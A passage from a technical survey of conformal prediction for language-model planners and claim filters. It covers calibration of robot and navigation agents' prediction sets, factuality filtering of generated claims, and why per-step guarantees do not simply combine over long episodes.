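| KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 1.72 | 58% | 92% |
| Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 2.04 | 72% | 100% |
| No help | 41% | 38% | – | 0% | 0% |

KnowNo came within one percentage point of its target, but with 50 trials the standard error is about six points. Without the adjustment, Simple Set triggered requests for help in 87% of steps at the same nominal error rate.

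The robot asked for help in all but 4 of the 50 trials. Twelve plans failed, so at least eight failures happened in trials where the robot asked for help at some point. If each of the three items took one step, the robot asked about 1.7 questions per trial. At that rate, a person who answered 5% of questions wrongly could add nearly nine percentage points to the failure rate, far more than in the single-decision kitchen test.

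The questions also seem to have been spread evenly over the trials. If the robot had asked at each of three steps with an independent chance of 58%, it would have asked at least once in 93% of trials, almost exactly the observed figure. Extending this rough calculation gives a check on how well KnowNo chose when to ask. A plan success rate of 41% without help corresponds to 74% per step. If a person had supplied the right action at a random 58% of steps, about 71% of plans would have succeeded. KnowNo's 76% is higher, but chance could explain the difference in 50 trials. As in the kitchen, the comparison puts KnowNo at a disadvantage.

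### Routes through unfamiliar buildings

Feliren and colleagues apply the same idea to agents that navigate scanned buildings. The agent receives an instruction and, at each panoramic viewpoint, chooses whether to move to a neighboring one or stop. The length of the route and the number of options at each viewpoint both vary.

These agents show what goes wrong when an engineer pools the steps. At most viewpoints the right move is obvious and the agent's policy (the model that picks its moves) gives it nearly all the probability, so most step scores are close to zero. With α = 0.30, the threshold only has to exceed about 70% of the scores, so it can also be close to zero. Feliren and colleagues tested four policies, and for two of them, DUET and HAMT, the sets then contained only the policy's most probable action. An agent with such sets never asks for help, and the user's choice of α no longer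 makes a practical difference.

Their method, ENCP, uses the highest step score of each episode, which is equivalent to using the lowest confidence, as KnowNo does, when the score is one minus the probability. It also divides every score by 2 − p_max, where p_max is the highest probability the policy gives to any action at that step. This lets more actions into the set when the policy is unsure. With a threshold of 0.50 and a p_max of 0.50, an action needs a probability of only 0.25 to enter the set, instead of 0.50 without the division. The same proof applies because the formula is fixed before calibration. The researchers also trained a small network to choose the divisor, but this produced larger sets without consistently improving coverage.

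Calibration used buildings that the policies had seen in training, and testing used new ones. The table gives the results on the R2R benchmark with a target coverage of 90%. Coverage here is the average share of steps at which the prediction set contained the correct action, not the share of episodes in which it did so at every step.

| Policy | Step coverage, pooled | Set size, pooled | Step coverage, ENCP | Set size, ENCP |
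|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUET | 85.4% | 2.6 | 96.5% | 6.7 |
| HAMT | 88.3% | 2.4 | 94.3% | 3.8 |
| Recurrent VLN-BERT (PREVALENT) | 87.3% | 2.7 | 97.2% | 4.5 |
| Recurrent VLN-BERT (OSCAR) | 88.6% | 3.1 | 97.1% | 4.5 |

ENCP met its step-coverage target in every case Feliren and colleagues report, including on a second benchmark, REVERIE, but its sets were much larger. They attribute the pooled method's shortfall to its treatment of steps as separate cases. That explains why the method gives no guarantee for whole routes, but it can hardly be the main reason step coverage fell below 90%. With plenty of calibration routes from the same buildings as the test routes, a pooled threshold should cover close to 90% of steps. The change of buildings is a more likely cause, because a policy tends to be overconfident in places it hasn't seen. The results for HAMT on REVERIE support this explanation.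 That is the only combination of policy and benchmark where the pooled method met its targets, and the only one where ENCP's episode coverage held up in new buildings.

The theorem concerns episode coverage, which behaves as the theorem predicts. When Feliren and colleagues drew calibration and test routes at random from the same pool 300 times, average episode coverage came within 0.2 percentage points of the target in all six combinations they tried. When they calibrated on familiar buildings and tested on new ones, it fell below the target in five of the six. Episode coverage can fall short even when step coverage is high. DUET's sets covered 96.5% of steps on R2R, but if each route had six steps and the misses fell on different routes, 21% of routes would contain a miss.

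The researchers also tested ENCP's rule of asking a question when the action set exceeds a size limit, with the simulator supplying the correct move. DUET alone completed 71.2% of routes. A limit of 15 actions raised this to 76.9%, with questions at 6.4% of steps. A limit of eight gave 91.1% with questions at 32.3% of steps, and a limit of one gave 98.8% with questions at 68.7%.

ENCP's coverage guarantee does not apply to these assisted runs, as Feliren and colleagues point out, because each intervention changes what the agent sees next. It covers only an agent that navigates unaided, including when it takes wrong turns. KnowNo is calibrated on contexts that follow from correct actions, so its guarantee holds when a person helps whenever the set has more than one action, but only until the robot makes a mistake. An engineer who wants to use prediction sets to trigger help should therefore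 collect calibration episodes the way KnowNo does.

### Several robots, one sequence

The number of possible joint actions grows exponentially with the number of robots in a team. In the household simulation in *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (Wang, He and Kantaros, 2024), each robot has 28 options at every time step. Two robots therefore have 784 joint options, and fifteen have about 5 × 10²¹, far too many to score.

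The S-ATLAS planner lets the robots choose one after another. Each robot's prompt contains the mission and all decisions so far, including those its teammates have just made for the same time step. Three robots planning over five time steps produce a single sequence of 15 decisions, so sequence-level calibration applies directly. The prediction sets also show which robot's decision is uncertain, which a set of joint actions would not.

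For teams of two robots, Wang and colleagues could still compare S-ATLAS with scoring all 784 joint options. With Llama-3-8B and a 90% target, S-ATLAS needed a person's help at a rate of 8% instead of 30%, and made a plan in 4 minutes instead of 24. They also tried KnowNo's shortcut, in which the model writes four candidate joint actions. This worked for one robot, but the four candidates included a valid one in only 48% of planning steps with three robots and 20% with ten.

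On 110 missions planned by GPT-3.5 for teams of up to fifteen robots, 94.6% of plans were correct at a 90% target and 96.6% at a 95% target. The robots asked for help with 4.4% of decisions at the lower target and 8.1% at the higher one. Each test used only 30 calibration episodes. With so few, the threshold for a 95% target is the highest of the 30 scores, and the rank argument gives an expected success rate of 30/31, or 96.8%, very close to the observed 96.6%.

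S-ATLAS has an optional feature that is harder to reconcile with the proof. Before asking a person, the robots can restart the time step in a different order, because the order sometimes affects the model's confidence. In a small trial, this removed the need for a question in two of five cases. Wang and colleagues argue that the guarantee still holds because the order may vary in the calibration episodes too. But the robots keep retrying until every set contains a single action, which favors orders that make the model confident, whether or not it is right. Orders aren't selected this way in the calibration episodes. The main experiments left the feature off, so their success rates don't show whether the guarantee holds when it is on.

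### Formulas built symbol by symbol

In ConformalNL2LTL, the "actions" are symbols in a formula. Linear temporal logic is a formal language for tasks that unfold over time, with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Given a correct formula, existing planning software can work out a route that provably satisfies it, so the weak point is the translation from ordinary language. The instruction "pick up the red box and place it in storage" becomes

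◇(p_red_box ∧ ◇(storage ∧ pd)),

which means that the robot eventually picks up the red box and, after that, eventually puts down what it carries in the storage area. The program builds such a formula one operator or proposition at a time and includes the unfinished formula in the next prompt. A wrong symbol early on therefore affects everything after it.

Sundarsingh and colleagues query GPT-4o ten times at each step and use each answer's share of the ten responses as the confidence in that answer. Answers that mean the same thing, such as "car" and "vehicle", count as one. This method doesn't need the model's internal probabilities, which its provider may not reveal.

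To ask the user fewer questions, the program first consults a second model, DeepSeek-V3. When GPT-4o's set contains several answers, the program keeps only those that are also in DeepSeek-V3's set. This could easily remove the correct answer, so the episode's score is based on the lowest confidence that either model assigns to a correct answer at any step. If the new episode's score is below the threshold, the correct answer is in both sets at every step, so the program keeps it.

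The researchers calibrated on 200 robot delivery tasks and tested on 20, and repeated this ten times for each target.

| Target | Correct, with second model | Formulas needing a person | Correct, without second model | Formulas needing a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 94.4% | 0% | 95.3% | 30% |
| 97% | 96.8% | 2.5% | 97.0% | 36% |
| 99% | 99.2% | 4% | 98.2% | 36.5% |

The success rates match the targets to within sampling error, and the second model takes over most of the work a person would otherwise do. Always picking GPT-4o's most frequent answer, without calibration or help, gave a success rate of 87.4% on a similar set of tasks.

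"Correct" here means correct according to whoever labeled the calibration set. One test instruction tells the robot to avoid region 5 until it reaches street 4 "while" delivering a pass. Depending on the reading of "while", the delivery may or may not begin before the robot reaches street 4. Sundarsingh and colleagues chose one reading and counted the other as an error. If the person giving the instructions reads them differently from the person who labeled the calibration set, the calibration and test tasks are no longer exchangeable.

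They also kept the calibration set of delivery tasks and tested the program on new kinds of instruction, such as relaying messages, greeting people and exploring an area. The success rate dropped to 79.5%, 80.5% and 84.5% for the three targets. Requests for help barely increased, which should worry a user more than the drop in success. At the 99% target, failures rose from under 1% to 15.5%, while the share of formulas that needed a person rose only from 4% to 6%. In most failures, the correct answer was missing from at least one model's set.

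### The same maximum in a language pipeline

The proof doesn't require the steps to be actions. *PASC* (Kotte, 2026) applies it to a pipeline of three language models, each working on the previous model's output. The first finds names in a sentence, the second links them to entries in a knowledge base, and the third assigns each a type, such as person or organization. PASC takes the highest of the three nonconformity scores for each sentence and calibrates on that.

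On news text with a 90% target, PASC reached 96.4% joint coverage of the three stages. Separate 90% thresholds for each stage reached 86.5%, and dividing the permitted error among the stages gave 93.4%. With an 80% target, PASC reached only 76.6%. Neither PASC result quite matches the theorem. With 1,000 exchangeable calibration sentences, coverage should be 90.0% to 90.1% for the 90% target if there are no ties, and at least 80% for the 80% target. The test sentences were probably somewhat harder than the calibration sentences, which may partly explain the mismatch. In one of Kotte's checks, a 90% threshold for the first stage alone covered 86.0% of the test sentences, but an average of 90.2% after Kotte mixed the two sets and split them again at random.

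The larger problem is that PASC's scores use the probability of the label that each model chose, whereas KnowNo and the other planners use the probability of the *correct* action. A sentence therefore counts as covered when none of the three models gave its chosen label an unusually low probability. If the second model links "Paris" in an article about France to the city in Texas with high probability, the sentence still counts. It is therefore also hard to learn much from PASC's 100% coverage on Twitter posts and Wikipedia text after calibration on news. Kotte acknowledges that PASC does not make an incorrect pipeline correct. He suggests using it for agents that combine a planner, tools and a critic, but did not test this. Someone would first have to label the correct output of every stage of such an agent, as Ren and colleagues did for every step of their 400 episodes.

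## What does filtering a model's claims guarantee?

The planners above choose from a short list of actions. A model that writes a biography or answers a medical question has no such list, because the number of possible texts is practically endless. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) extended conformal prediction to such texts in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*. Their method, conformal factuality, splits a response into claims and removes those with low confidence scores. It sets the cut-off so that, with probability at least 1−α, every remaining claim is correct.

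### Correctness as coverage

A conformal guarantee concerns whether a set contains the right answer, but here the output is a single text. The link between the two is entailment. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. For any text y, let E(y) be the set of all statements that entail it, and let y* be the reference, meaning the body of knowledge against which someone checks the text. Then

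y is correct ⇔ y* entails y ⇔ y* is in E(y).

E(y) therefore serves as the prediction set, though nobody has to list its members. The text is correct exactly when E(y) contains the reference.

Suppose the reference states that Abraham Lincoln was born at Sinking Spring Farm in Hodgenville, Kentucky. The set of statements that entail "Lincoln was born in Kentucky" includes this one, along with statements that he was born elsewhere in Kentucky. The set for "Lincoln was born in the United States" is larger. Making a text vaguer or removing a claim enlarges its set, so the text is more likely to be correct, just as a planner with a looser threshold is more likely to include the right action. An empty text makes no claims, so every statement entails it and it always counts as correct.

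### One response with five claims

The method needs a confidence score for each claim. Mohri and Hashimoto had GPT-4 split each response into claims, then sampled five more responses to the same question and counted how many supported each claim. They also tried asking GPT-4 directly for its confidence. Models asked this way tend to give the same few numbers, so *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) adds a little random noise to break ties, as Mohri and Hashimoto did.

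Here is an invented response about Marie Curie, with invented confidence scores.

| Claim | Confidence | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| She won two Nobel Prizes. | 0.97 | Yes |
| She was born in Warsaw. | 0.90 | Yes |
| She was born in 1869. | 0.71 | No (1867) |
| She was the first female professor at the University of Paris. | 0.60 | Yes |
| She died in 1936. | 0.35 | No (1934) |

Suppose this response belongs to the calibration set and the filter keeps claims with confidence above a threshold. The response's nonconformity score is the lowest threshold that removes every false claim. This equals the confidence of the most confident false claim, or zero if there is none. As in sequence-level calibration, the worst item determines the score. Here the score is 0.71, the confidence of the false birth year.

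The threshold is the usual conformal quantile of the calibration responses' scores. The filter removes every false claim from a new response exactly when that response's score is at or below the threshold. By the rank argument, this happens with probability at least 1−α.

If the threshold for α = 0.1 is 0.80, the filter keeps only the first two claims in the response above. It removes both errors, but also the true claim about the professorship. If a looser target gives a threshold of 0.65, the filter also keeps the false birth year, and the whole response counts as a failure even though two of its three remaining claims are true.

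Calibration requires someone to check the claims, but filtering a new response requires only the confidence scores. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) therefore defines two separate functions, one that compares a claim with the reference and one that estimates how likely the claim is to be wrong.

Finally, a language model turns the remaining claims back into prose. The proof covers this prose only if the rewriting neither adds nor drops a claim. Mohri and Hashimoto suggest showing the list of claims alongside the text so that readers can compare the two.

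### All the claims of one response

The guarantee covers all the retained claims in a response together, so it is much stricter than a limit on the share of false claims. If each claim in a 20-claim response has an independent 1% chance of being false, only about 82% of such responses are free of errors. However, the guarantee doesn't limit how many false claims a failing response contains. It also applies to each response separately, so an agent that reads many filtered responses in an episode has many chances to encounter a false claim.

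*IntroConformal* (2026), which filters claims about images, instead bounds the expected share of false claims among those retained. With a 10% limit, every response could contain ten claims, one of them false. This share can rise or fall as the filter gets stricter. In the Marie Curie example, it is 40% with all five claims, 25% after the filter drops the year of death, and 33% after it also drops the professorship. The basic rule of conformal risk control therefore doesn't apply, and bounding this share requires an extra argument.

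The guarantee is easy to satisfy because an empty response counts as correct. If a model's responses are entirely correct 30% of the time, a program could reach 80% without examining any claims, by deleting 71% of the responses at random (0.71 + 0.29 × 0.30 ≈ 0.80). Random deletion is therefore a baseline for judging the original experiments, which Mohri and Hashimoto ran on GPT-4 in the winter of 2023–24. They used biographies from the FActScore benchmark, search-engine questions from NaturalQuestions, and competition problems from MATH. The last column below shows the average share of claims that would remain if whole responses were deleted at random to reach the same level of correctness.

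| Dataset | Fully correct, unfiltered | Fully correct, filtered | Claims kept by the filter | Claims kept by random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 30% | 80% | about 50% | 29% |
| NaturalQuestions | 78% | 93% | about 75% | 32% |
| MATH | 75% | about 90% | about 90% | 40% |

On MATH, stricter filtering raised the share of fully correct responses to 95%. The filter kept far more claims than random deletion would have, so the confidence scores were informative. Most biographies lost around half their claims, but some were left with no biographical information, which still counts as a success. For example, the filtered biography of the high jumper Luis Guillermo Rivera contained only an admission of uncertainty and advice to use a search engine.

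In these small experiments, Mohri and Hashimoto labeled 50 responses per dataset by hand and randomly split them into equal calibration and test sets 1,000 times. Correctness averaged over the splits closely matched the targets, but its standard deviation across splits was about nine percentage points. With 25 calibration responses, the method also can't guarantee more than about 96% correctness without deleting every claim, because the error rate α can't be below 1/26.

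### Thresholds that depend on the question

A single threshold for all questions gives different error rates for different kinds of question. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, generated 8,516 short biographies of people with Wikipedia pages and grouped them by how often people viewed those pages. With one threshold, responses about obscure people were less reliable than one would expect from the guarantee.

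Their remedy is to let the threshold depend on features of the question. They fit it by quantile regression. Let r be a calibration response's score minus its threshold. The regression minimizes the sum of

(1−α) · max(r, 0) + α · max(−r, 0).

With α = 0.1, a score above the threshold is penalized nine times as much as one the same distance below it, so the best constant threshold leaves about 10% of scores above it. If the threshold can vary by group, about 10% of the scores in each group lie above it. The fit includes the new response with a provisional score, which preserves exchangeability, and a small random adjustment makes the coverage exact. In the biography test, which allowed up to three false claims, the error rate was then on target at every level of popularity. The filter kept more claims about well-known people and fewer about obscure ones.

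Cherian and colleagues also let the guaranteed probability that a response is fully correct vary. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered the question "How often is a shingles vaccine required?" with a few sentences of advice. A 90% guarantee required deleting nearly all of them, while a 63% guarantee left almost the whole answer. For each question, their program predicts which probability will preserve at least 70% of the claims and reports it to the user. On medical questions, the reported probabilities ranged from 50% to 85% and were accurate, meaning that responses labeled about 70% were fully correct about 70% of the time. The user learns how far to trust each answer, but more than a third of answers labeled 63% may contain a false claim.

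A third change combined four confidence scores with learned weights. At a fixed 90% target, this raised the share of medical claims kept from 24% to 39%. The filter still deleted about three fifths of the claims, and these can include true warnings that the user needed.

### Claims that depend on one another

In one of Mohri and Hashimoto's examples, the filter removed the claim that the high jumper Sharad Kumar had polio as a child. The filtered biography still says that he pursued sports "despite his condition", without saying what the condition was. This is a small flaw in a biography, but a missing step in a mathematical argument can leave later steps without support. A proof that √2 is irrational assumes that √2 = p/q and derives p² = 2q², so p² is even. If the filter deletes the equation and keeps the conclusion, the reader can't tell where the conclusion came from.

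Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, therefore set a stricter standard, which they call coherent factuality. Each retained claim must follow from the question, accepted background knowledge and the retained claims before it. They have GPT-4o draw a graph of which claims depend on which. At each candidate threshold, the program removes the claims that are too risky, then every claim that depends on a removed one. For each calibration solution, they find the threshold at which the filtered version first stops being coherent, and they set the final threshold at the usual quantile of these values.

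On MATH problems, this method reached 90% coherent factuality while keeping close to 80% of the claims. Filtering claims independently missed its targets under this stricter standard. Rubin-Toles and colleagues also asked GPT to complete the filtered solutions. It got 28% of the problems wrong without a filtered solution to build on. Starting from solutions filtered coherently at α = 0.05, it got 10% wrong, compared with 26% for solutions filtered claim by claim.

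But a coherent solution may stop before it reaches an answer. At α = 0.1, only 64% of the error-free outputs contained the correct final answer, the same share as with independent filtering.

*Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) objects that the method assumes access to the true logical dependencies, which may not be available. How serious this is depends on the labels. If people judge directly whether each filtered solution holds together, the lower bound of 1−α needs only exchangeability, and a bad dependency graph only makes the filter delete more than necessary. Rubin-Toles and colleagues also used labels that took less work to collect, where people marked individual claims and the graph supplied the dependencies. With these labels, a missing dependency can make an incoherent solution count as correct. On MATH, thresholds calibrated with these labels still met their targets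 when people judged the results directly. But GPT-4o had trouble drawing graphs for longer solutions, and its graphs for biographies made no sense.

### Keeping the beginning of a solution

A method can avoid the graph by keeping an unbroken run of steps from the start of the solution, because each step is then kept along with everything it relies on. *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (Cheung, Veeraraghavan and colleagues, 2026) presents one such method, CROP. A scoring model rates each step's risk of error, and CROP keeps every step before the first one whose risk exceeds a threshold λ.

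Raising λ can only lengthen the retained prefix, and any error already in it remains. The loss, which is 1 if the prefix contains an error and 0 otherwise, therefore never decreases as λ rises. This lets CROP set λ by conformal risk control, as with the gate that halts an agent at the first risky action.

In one example, a boy has 30 fire cards, 20 grass cards and 40 water cards. He loses 8 water cards and buys 14 grass cards. The question is how likely a random card is to be a water card. The model correctly calculated that he had 90 cards at the start and 32 water cards after the loss. It then calculated the new total as 90 + 14 = 104, without subtracting the 8 lost cards. That step had a risk score of 0.473, above the threshold of 0.156, so CROP kept only the first two steps. A second model continued from there with a total of 96 and got the right answer, 33%.

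At α = 0.05, CROP kept 97.2% of steps on a set of arithmetic problems and 81.6% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. A calibrated method that keeps or rejects whole solutions kept 95.8% and 77.9%. The gain on GSM8K is uncertain because the confidence intervals overlap. CROP returned nothing for 6.4% of the GSM8K solutions.

A scoring model that separates right steps from wrong ones well on average doesn't always yield the longest prefixes. A false alarm at step 2 of a correct ten-step solution discards nine good steps, while one at step 10 discards only the last. Cheung and colleagues found several cases where the scorer that ranked steps better kept less of the solution, so they recommend choosing a scorer by the length of its calibrated prefixes.

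Four language models were also given the prefixes to finish. In five of the eight combinations of model and dataset, starting from a prefix produced more correct answers than starting from the question alone, the full solution or the output of the keep-or-reject method. Llama 3.1 did slightly worse with prefixes on both datasets. A Llama model had written the original solutions, and Llama 3.1 tended to repeat their wrong answers when it saw part of the reasoning.

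The guarantee allows failures in 5% of cases, and these failures can hurt accuracy. When the prefix included an error, the models' accuracy was 20 percentage points lower than if they had seen only the question. Failures also tended to be more common than average among the longest solutions and the hardest problems.

### Training the scores

A filter with a poor score has to delete many true claims to remove the false ones. Hittesdorf, Salzetta and Cheng (2026), in *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality*, report that at targets above 90%, the score used for coherent factuality can remove up to 60% of true claims. That score depends on how often a claim reappears when the model answers again. One of their MATH solutions used Vieta's formulas, which relate the coefficients of a polynomial to its roots. The model rarely used them when asked again, so key steps had a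 frequency of zero and the filter deleted all 12 claims, although they were all correct.

Hittesdorf and colleagues trained a scorer on 30 features of each claim, such as its position, its place in the dependency graph and whether it fits the claims it builds on. They trained it to keep as many true claims as possible, replacing the filter's all-or-nothing steps with smooth approximations, as in CoFineLLM. They then used the scorer in the original filter, which kept nine of the twelve claims in the Vieta example.

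At a 97% target on MATH, the trained scorer kept an average of 1.76 claims per problem instead of 0.73. The solutions averaged 7.3 claims, so it still deleted about three quarters of the claims, even though 81% of the solutions contained no errors. At targets of 98% and 99%, it deleted every claim. On FELM, a second benchmark with shorter chains of reasoning, the older score kept more claims than the trained scorer at targets between 92% and 94%.

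When Hittesdorf and colleagues trained a standard classifier on the same features to tell true claims from false ones, the filter kept almost no claims at strict targets. The threshold depends on the false claims with the best scores, and a classifier can be accurate overall while giving a few false claims very good scores.

### False claims that look right

Many systems give the model reference documents to work from, which is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested claim filtering in such systems on biographies, MATH problems and NaturalQuestions, with open models of many sizes. They assumed perfect retrieval, so the reference always contained what the model needed.

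The main stress test used ordinary responses for calibration, then replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in the test responses with plausible false ones. GPT-5-nano wrote the false claims and kept only those it judged it could have produced by mistake. As the share of false claims rose, the proportion of error-free responses fell sharply below the target. On MATH, where changing one number is enough to make a claim false, the proportion dropped quickly even when only 10% of the true claims were replaced.

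The drop is steep because the guarantee applies to whole responses. In a response with ten true claims, replacing 10% of them introduces one false claim, and the whole response fails if the filter keeps it. Very strict targets raised correctness again, but the filter then removed most true claims.

Chen and colleagues then added false claims to the calibration set too. When 25% of the claims in the test responses were false, calibrating with only 10% false claims left correctness far below the target. Calibrating with 25% brought correctness back to the target, as the theorem predicts, but left many more responses empty. The scores could not separate the added claims from true ones, so the filter could only remove the added claims by deleting true ones as well.

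Counting empty responses as correct hides this drawback. Chen and colleagues therefore also report the share of responses with at least one claim left, and how often those responses are correct. Suppose a filter exactly meets a 90% target but leaves 60% of responses empty. The 10% of responses that contain a false claim are all among the 40% that still have text, so a quarter of the non-empty responses contain a false claim.

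Even without planted claims, correctness could fall below the target when the calibration data came from another model. Chen and colleagues set thresholds for a small Qwen model using the 50 GPT-4 responses per dataset that Mohri and Hashimoto had collected, and the shortfall was clearest on MATH. Some scorers stayed on target with the Qwen model, but only by deleting far more true claims, and they did worse with a Llama model. Replacing the model in such a system therefore requires new calibration data, even if the questions stay the same.

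On biographies, a small model that checks whether the reference supports a claim did at least as well as large language models asked for their confidence, and it used less than a hundredth of the computation. On MATH, the large language models kept more of the true claims.

### When a model does the labeling

The theorem takes the calibration labels as given, so "correct" means whatever the person or program that assigned them accepts. Mohri and Hashimoto counted subjective claims as correct. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) counts a claim as correct only if a verifier marks it as supported, and rejects irrelevant, unverifiable and false claims. A 90% guarantee therefore means different things in the two papers.

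Labeling thousands of claims by hand is expensive, so Cherian et al. and Chen et al. used language models as judges. With these labels, the guarantee is that, at least 90% of the time, the judge would accept every retained claim. Whether the retained claims are all correct that often depends on which mistakes the judge makes.

If the judge rejects true claims, the filter becomes too strict. Suppose the judge wrongly rejects 5% of true claims at random and each calibration response has ten true claims. About 40% of the responses then contain at least one wrongly rejected claim, and many of these claims have high confidence. To reach a 90% target, the threshold has to rise above most of them, so the filter deletes nearly everything.

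If the judge accepts false claims, the threshold can be too low. Suppose that after filtering, 2% of the retained claims are false ones that the judge would accept. With ten claims per response and independent errors, about 18% of responses contain at least one such claim. The guarantee already allows a 10% failure rate, so the true rate could be as high as 28%.

Studies of ordinary single-label classification also find that label errors can raise or lower coverage. *Label Noise Robustness of Conformal Prediction* (2022) concludes that noisy labels usually make prediction sets larger than necessary, so the coverage guarantee still holds, though adversarial noise can be an exception. *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels* (2023) proves that coverage can end up too high or too low, depending on how the noise relates to the scores. A judge's errors are probably not random. A false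 claim that sounds plausible may both get a high confidence score and pass the judge, especially if similar models do both jobs, and this combination lowers the threshold.

To check their judge, GPT-5-nano, Chen and colleagues had two graduate students label 200 claims from biographies. The judge agreed with the students on 76.5% and 77% of the claims, and the students agreed with each other on 73%. Chen and colleagues conclude that the judge is about as good as one human annotator. But agreement rates don't show whether the judge more often accepts false claims or rejects true ones. The students would also seldom agree on a whole response. If their disagreements were independent, they would differ on at least one claim in 96% of ten-claim responses. The claims that survive a filter may be easier to judge than the ones in this sample. An engineer can test this by having people check a sample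 of filtered responses, which also measures how often false claims get through.

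## Do separate step guarantees add up over an episode?

An engineer who can't calibrate on whole episodes may still have a guarantee for each step. For example, one team might calibrate the model that classifies a request and another the filter that removes doubtful claims, each guaranteeing a failure rate of at most α. Together, these guarantees limit the chance that at least one step fails during an episode, but the limit is loose and soon becomes useless as episodes get longer.

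### The range that step rates allow

Suppose each of T steps fails with probability α, where failure means that the prediction set misses the correct action or that a false claim survives the filter. Then

α ≤ P(at least one failure) ≤ min(1, Tα).

The lower limit holds because every episode in which step 1 fails counts as a failed episode. The upper limit, the union bound, comes from adding the T failure probabilities, which counts an episode more than once if several of its steps fail. *Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction* (2026) uses this bound to extend a one-step guarantee to k steps.

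Neither limit assumes anything about how the steps influence one another, and the step rates alone cannot narrow the range. For T = 20 and α = 5%, each row of this table is possible:

| How failures fall | Episodes with a failed step | Failed steps in such an episode |
|---|---|---|
| All in the same episodes | 5% | 20 |
| Independently | 64% | 1.6 on average |
| Never two in one episode | 100% | 1 |

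In the last row, each episode has one failed step, chosen at random, so each step fails one time in 20. All three rows average one failed step per episode, and someone who sees only the step rates can't tell the three agents apart.

To keep the chance of any failure over 50 steps to 5%, an engineer can divide the permitted error equally, which leaves 0.1% per step. A conformal threshold at that level needs at least 999 calibration cases for every step. With fewer, the prediction set has to include every option. If the failures all fell in the same episodes, 5% per step would have been enough, and the larger sets and extra questions would have been unnecessary.

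For numerical predictions, small errors can also build up when no step fails. *Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction* considers a model that predicts a system's state step by step. If every one-step error is at most q, and each step can multiply an existing error by at most L, the error after k steps is at most q(1 + L + … + Lᵏ⁻¹). With L = 1.2, the error after ten such steps can be about 26 times q.

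### A condition that makes the rates multiply

A stronger kind of step guarantee does compose. Suppose that step t fails with probability at most αₜ *given that all earlier steps succeeded*. The chain rule of probability then gives

P(no failure) ≥ (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂) … (1 − α_T).

This doesn't require independence. For 20 steps that each have at most a 5% chance of failure, it limits the chance of any failure to 64%, while the union bound allows 100%. The gain almost disappears at the low failure rates that users of long-running agents would want. To keep the total chance of failure to 5% over 50 steps, each step may fail with probability 0.1025%, compared with 0.1% under the union bound.

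Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, proves both bounds and points out that ordinary split conformal prediction doesn't supply the stronger condition. The split conformal guarantee for step t averages over all cases, including those in which an earlier step failed, so the failure rate can be much higher among episodes with no earlier failure. In the last row of the table, step 10 fails in 5% of all episodes, but only 55% of episodes reach it without an earlier failure, so its failure rate among those is 9%. Only 5% of episodes reach step 20 without an earlier failure, and all of them fail there.

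An engineer could calibrate each step on a fresh batch of episodes, using only those in which all earlier steps succeeded. But fewer episodes qualify at each later step. If 5% of the remaining episodes fail at each step, a batch of 1,000 leaves about 377 for step 20. Lin and colleagues raise the same problem for estimating these conditional failure rates, since the usable sample shrinks geometrically with episode length.

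### Two steps and one coin

Accurate confidence scores don't solve the problem either. Lin and colleagues prove this with a two-step agent whose success depends on a fair coin. In one version, both steps succeed on heads and fail on tails. In the other, step 1 succeeds on heads and step 2 on tails. Each step succeeds half the time in both versions, so a monitor that always reports 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated at each step. Multiplying its two reports gives 25%, but the true chance that both steps succeed is 50% in the first version and zero in the second.

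The second version depends on what counts as a successful step. If a step instead counted as successful only when the task could still succeed afterwards, step 1 would fail on heads because it makes the failure of step 2 certain, and the 50% report would no longer be calibrated. The episode would then succeed exactly when every step did. But nobody watching step 1 can see whether a successful continuation exists, so labeling the step is as hard as predicting the whole episode.

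For longer episodes, Lin and colleagues derive a formula for the effect of dependence. Let pₖ be the overall success rate at step k, and qₖ the success rate among episodes with no earlier failure. Let Rₖ₋₁ be the share of episodes with no failure before step k, and ρₖ the correlation between having no failure so far and succeeding at step k. Then

qₖ − pₖ = ρₖ · √(pₖ(1−pₖ)) · √((1−Rₖ₋₁)/Rₖ₋₁).

Multiplying the qₖ gives the chance of an episode without failures, but multiplying the pₖ generally does not. In the coin example, ρ₂ is 1 or −1, so the formula gives q₂ = 1 or 0, respectively.

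The last factor grows as failures accumulate, so the same correlation has a larger effect later in an episode. Suppose a step has an overall success rate of 95% and a correlation of 0.2. If 90% of episodes have had no failure before that step, it succeeds in 96.5% of those episodes. If only half have had none, it succeeds in 99.4% of them, so nearly all of its failures occur in episodes that already had an earlier failure.

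The error of the simple product is at most the sum of the absolute gaps between qₖ and pₖ. This bound is of little use for long episodes. In an example with 20 steps and a 90% success rate, it exceeds 100 percentage points once the correlation reaches about 0.13.

### Dependence in recorded runs

Lin and colleagues measured these quantities in ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent finds, moves and cleans objects. An agent based on Qwen3.5-9B played 512 episodes of up to 50 steps. They counted a step as correct if it did not increase the number of steps remaining to the goal, which the simulator's planner reports. The agent played each of the 134 games several times so that they could separate the effect of earlier errors from the difficulty of the game.

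Within games, the correlation was small but positive, at 0.035. Even so, multiplying the step success rates gave a chance of no wrong step well below the actual share of runs without one. For 20-step runs, the product was 49%, while 62% of runs had no wrong step. For 50-step runs, the figures were 14% and 27%. The union bound is even looser. If the wrong steps were spread evenly, it would allow up to 70% of the 20-step runs to contain one, compared with the 38% that did.

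The measured correlation depends heavily on how a correct step is defined. When Lin and colleagues required each step to bring the agent closer to the goal, the correlation rose from 0.035 to 0.395 for one model and from 0.021, which is indistinguishable from zero, to 0.265 for a second, Llama-3.1-8B. The study therefore doesn't provide a single "typical" correlation that can be applied to other agents.

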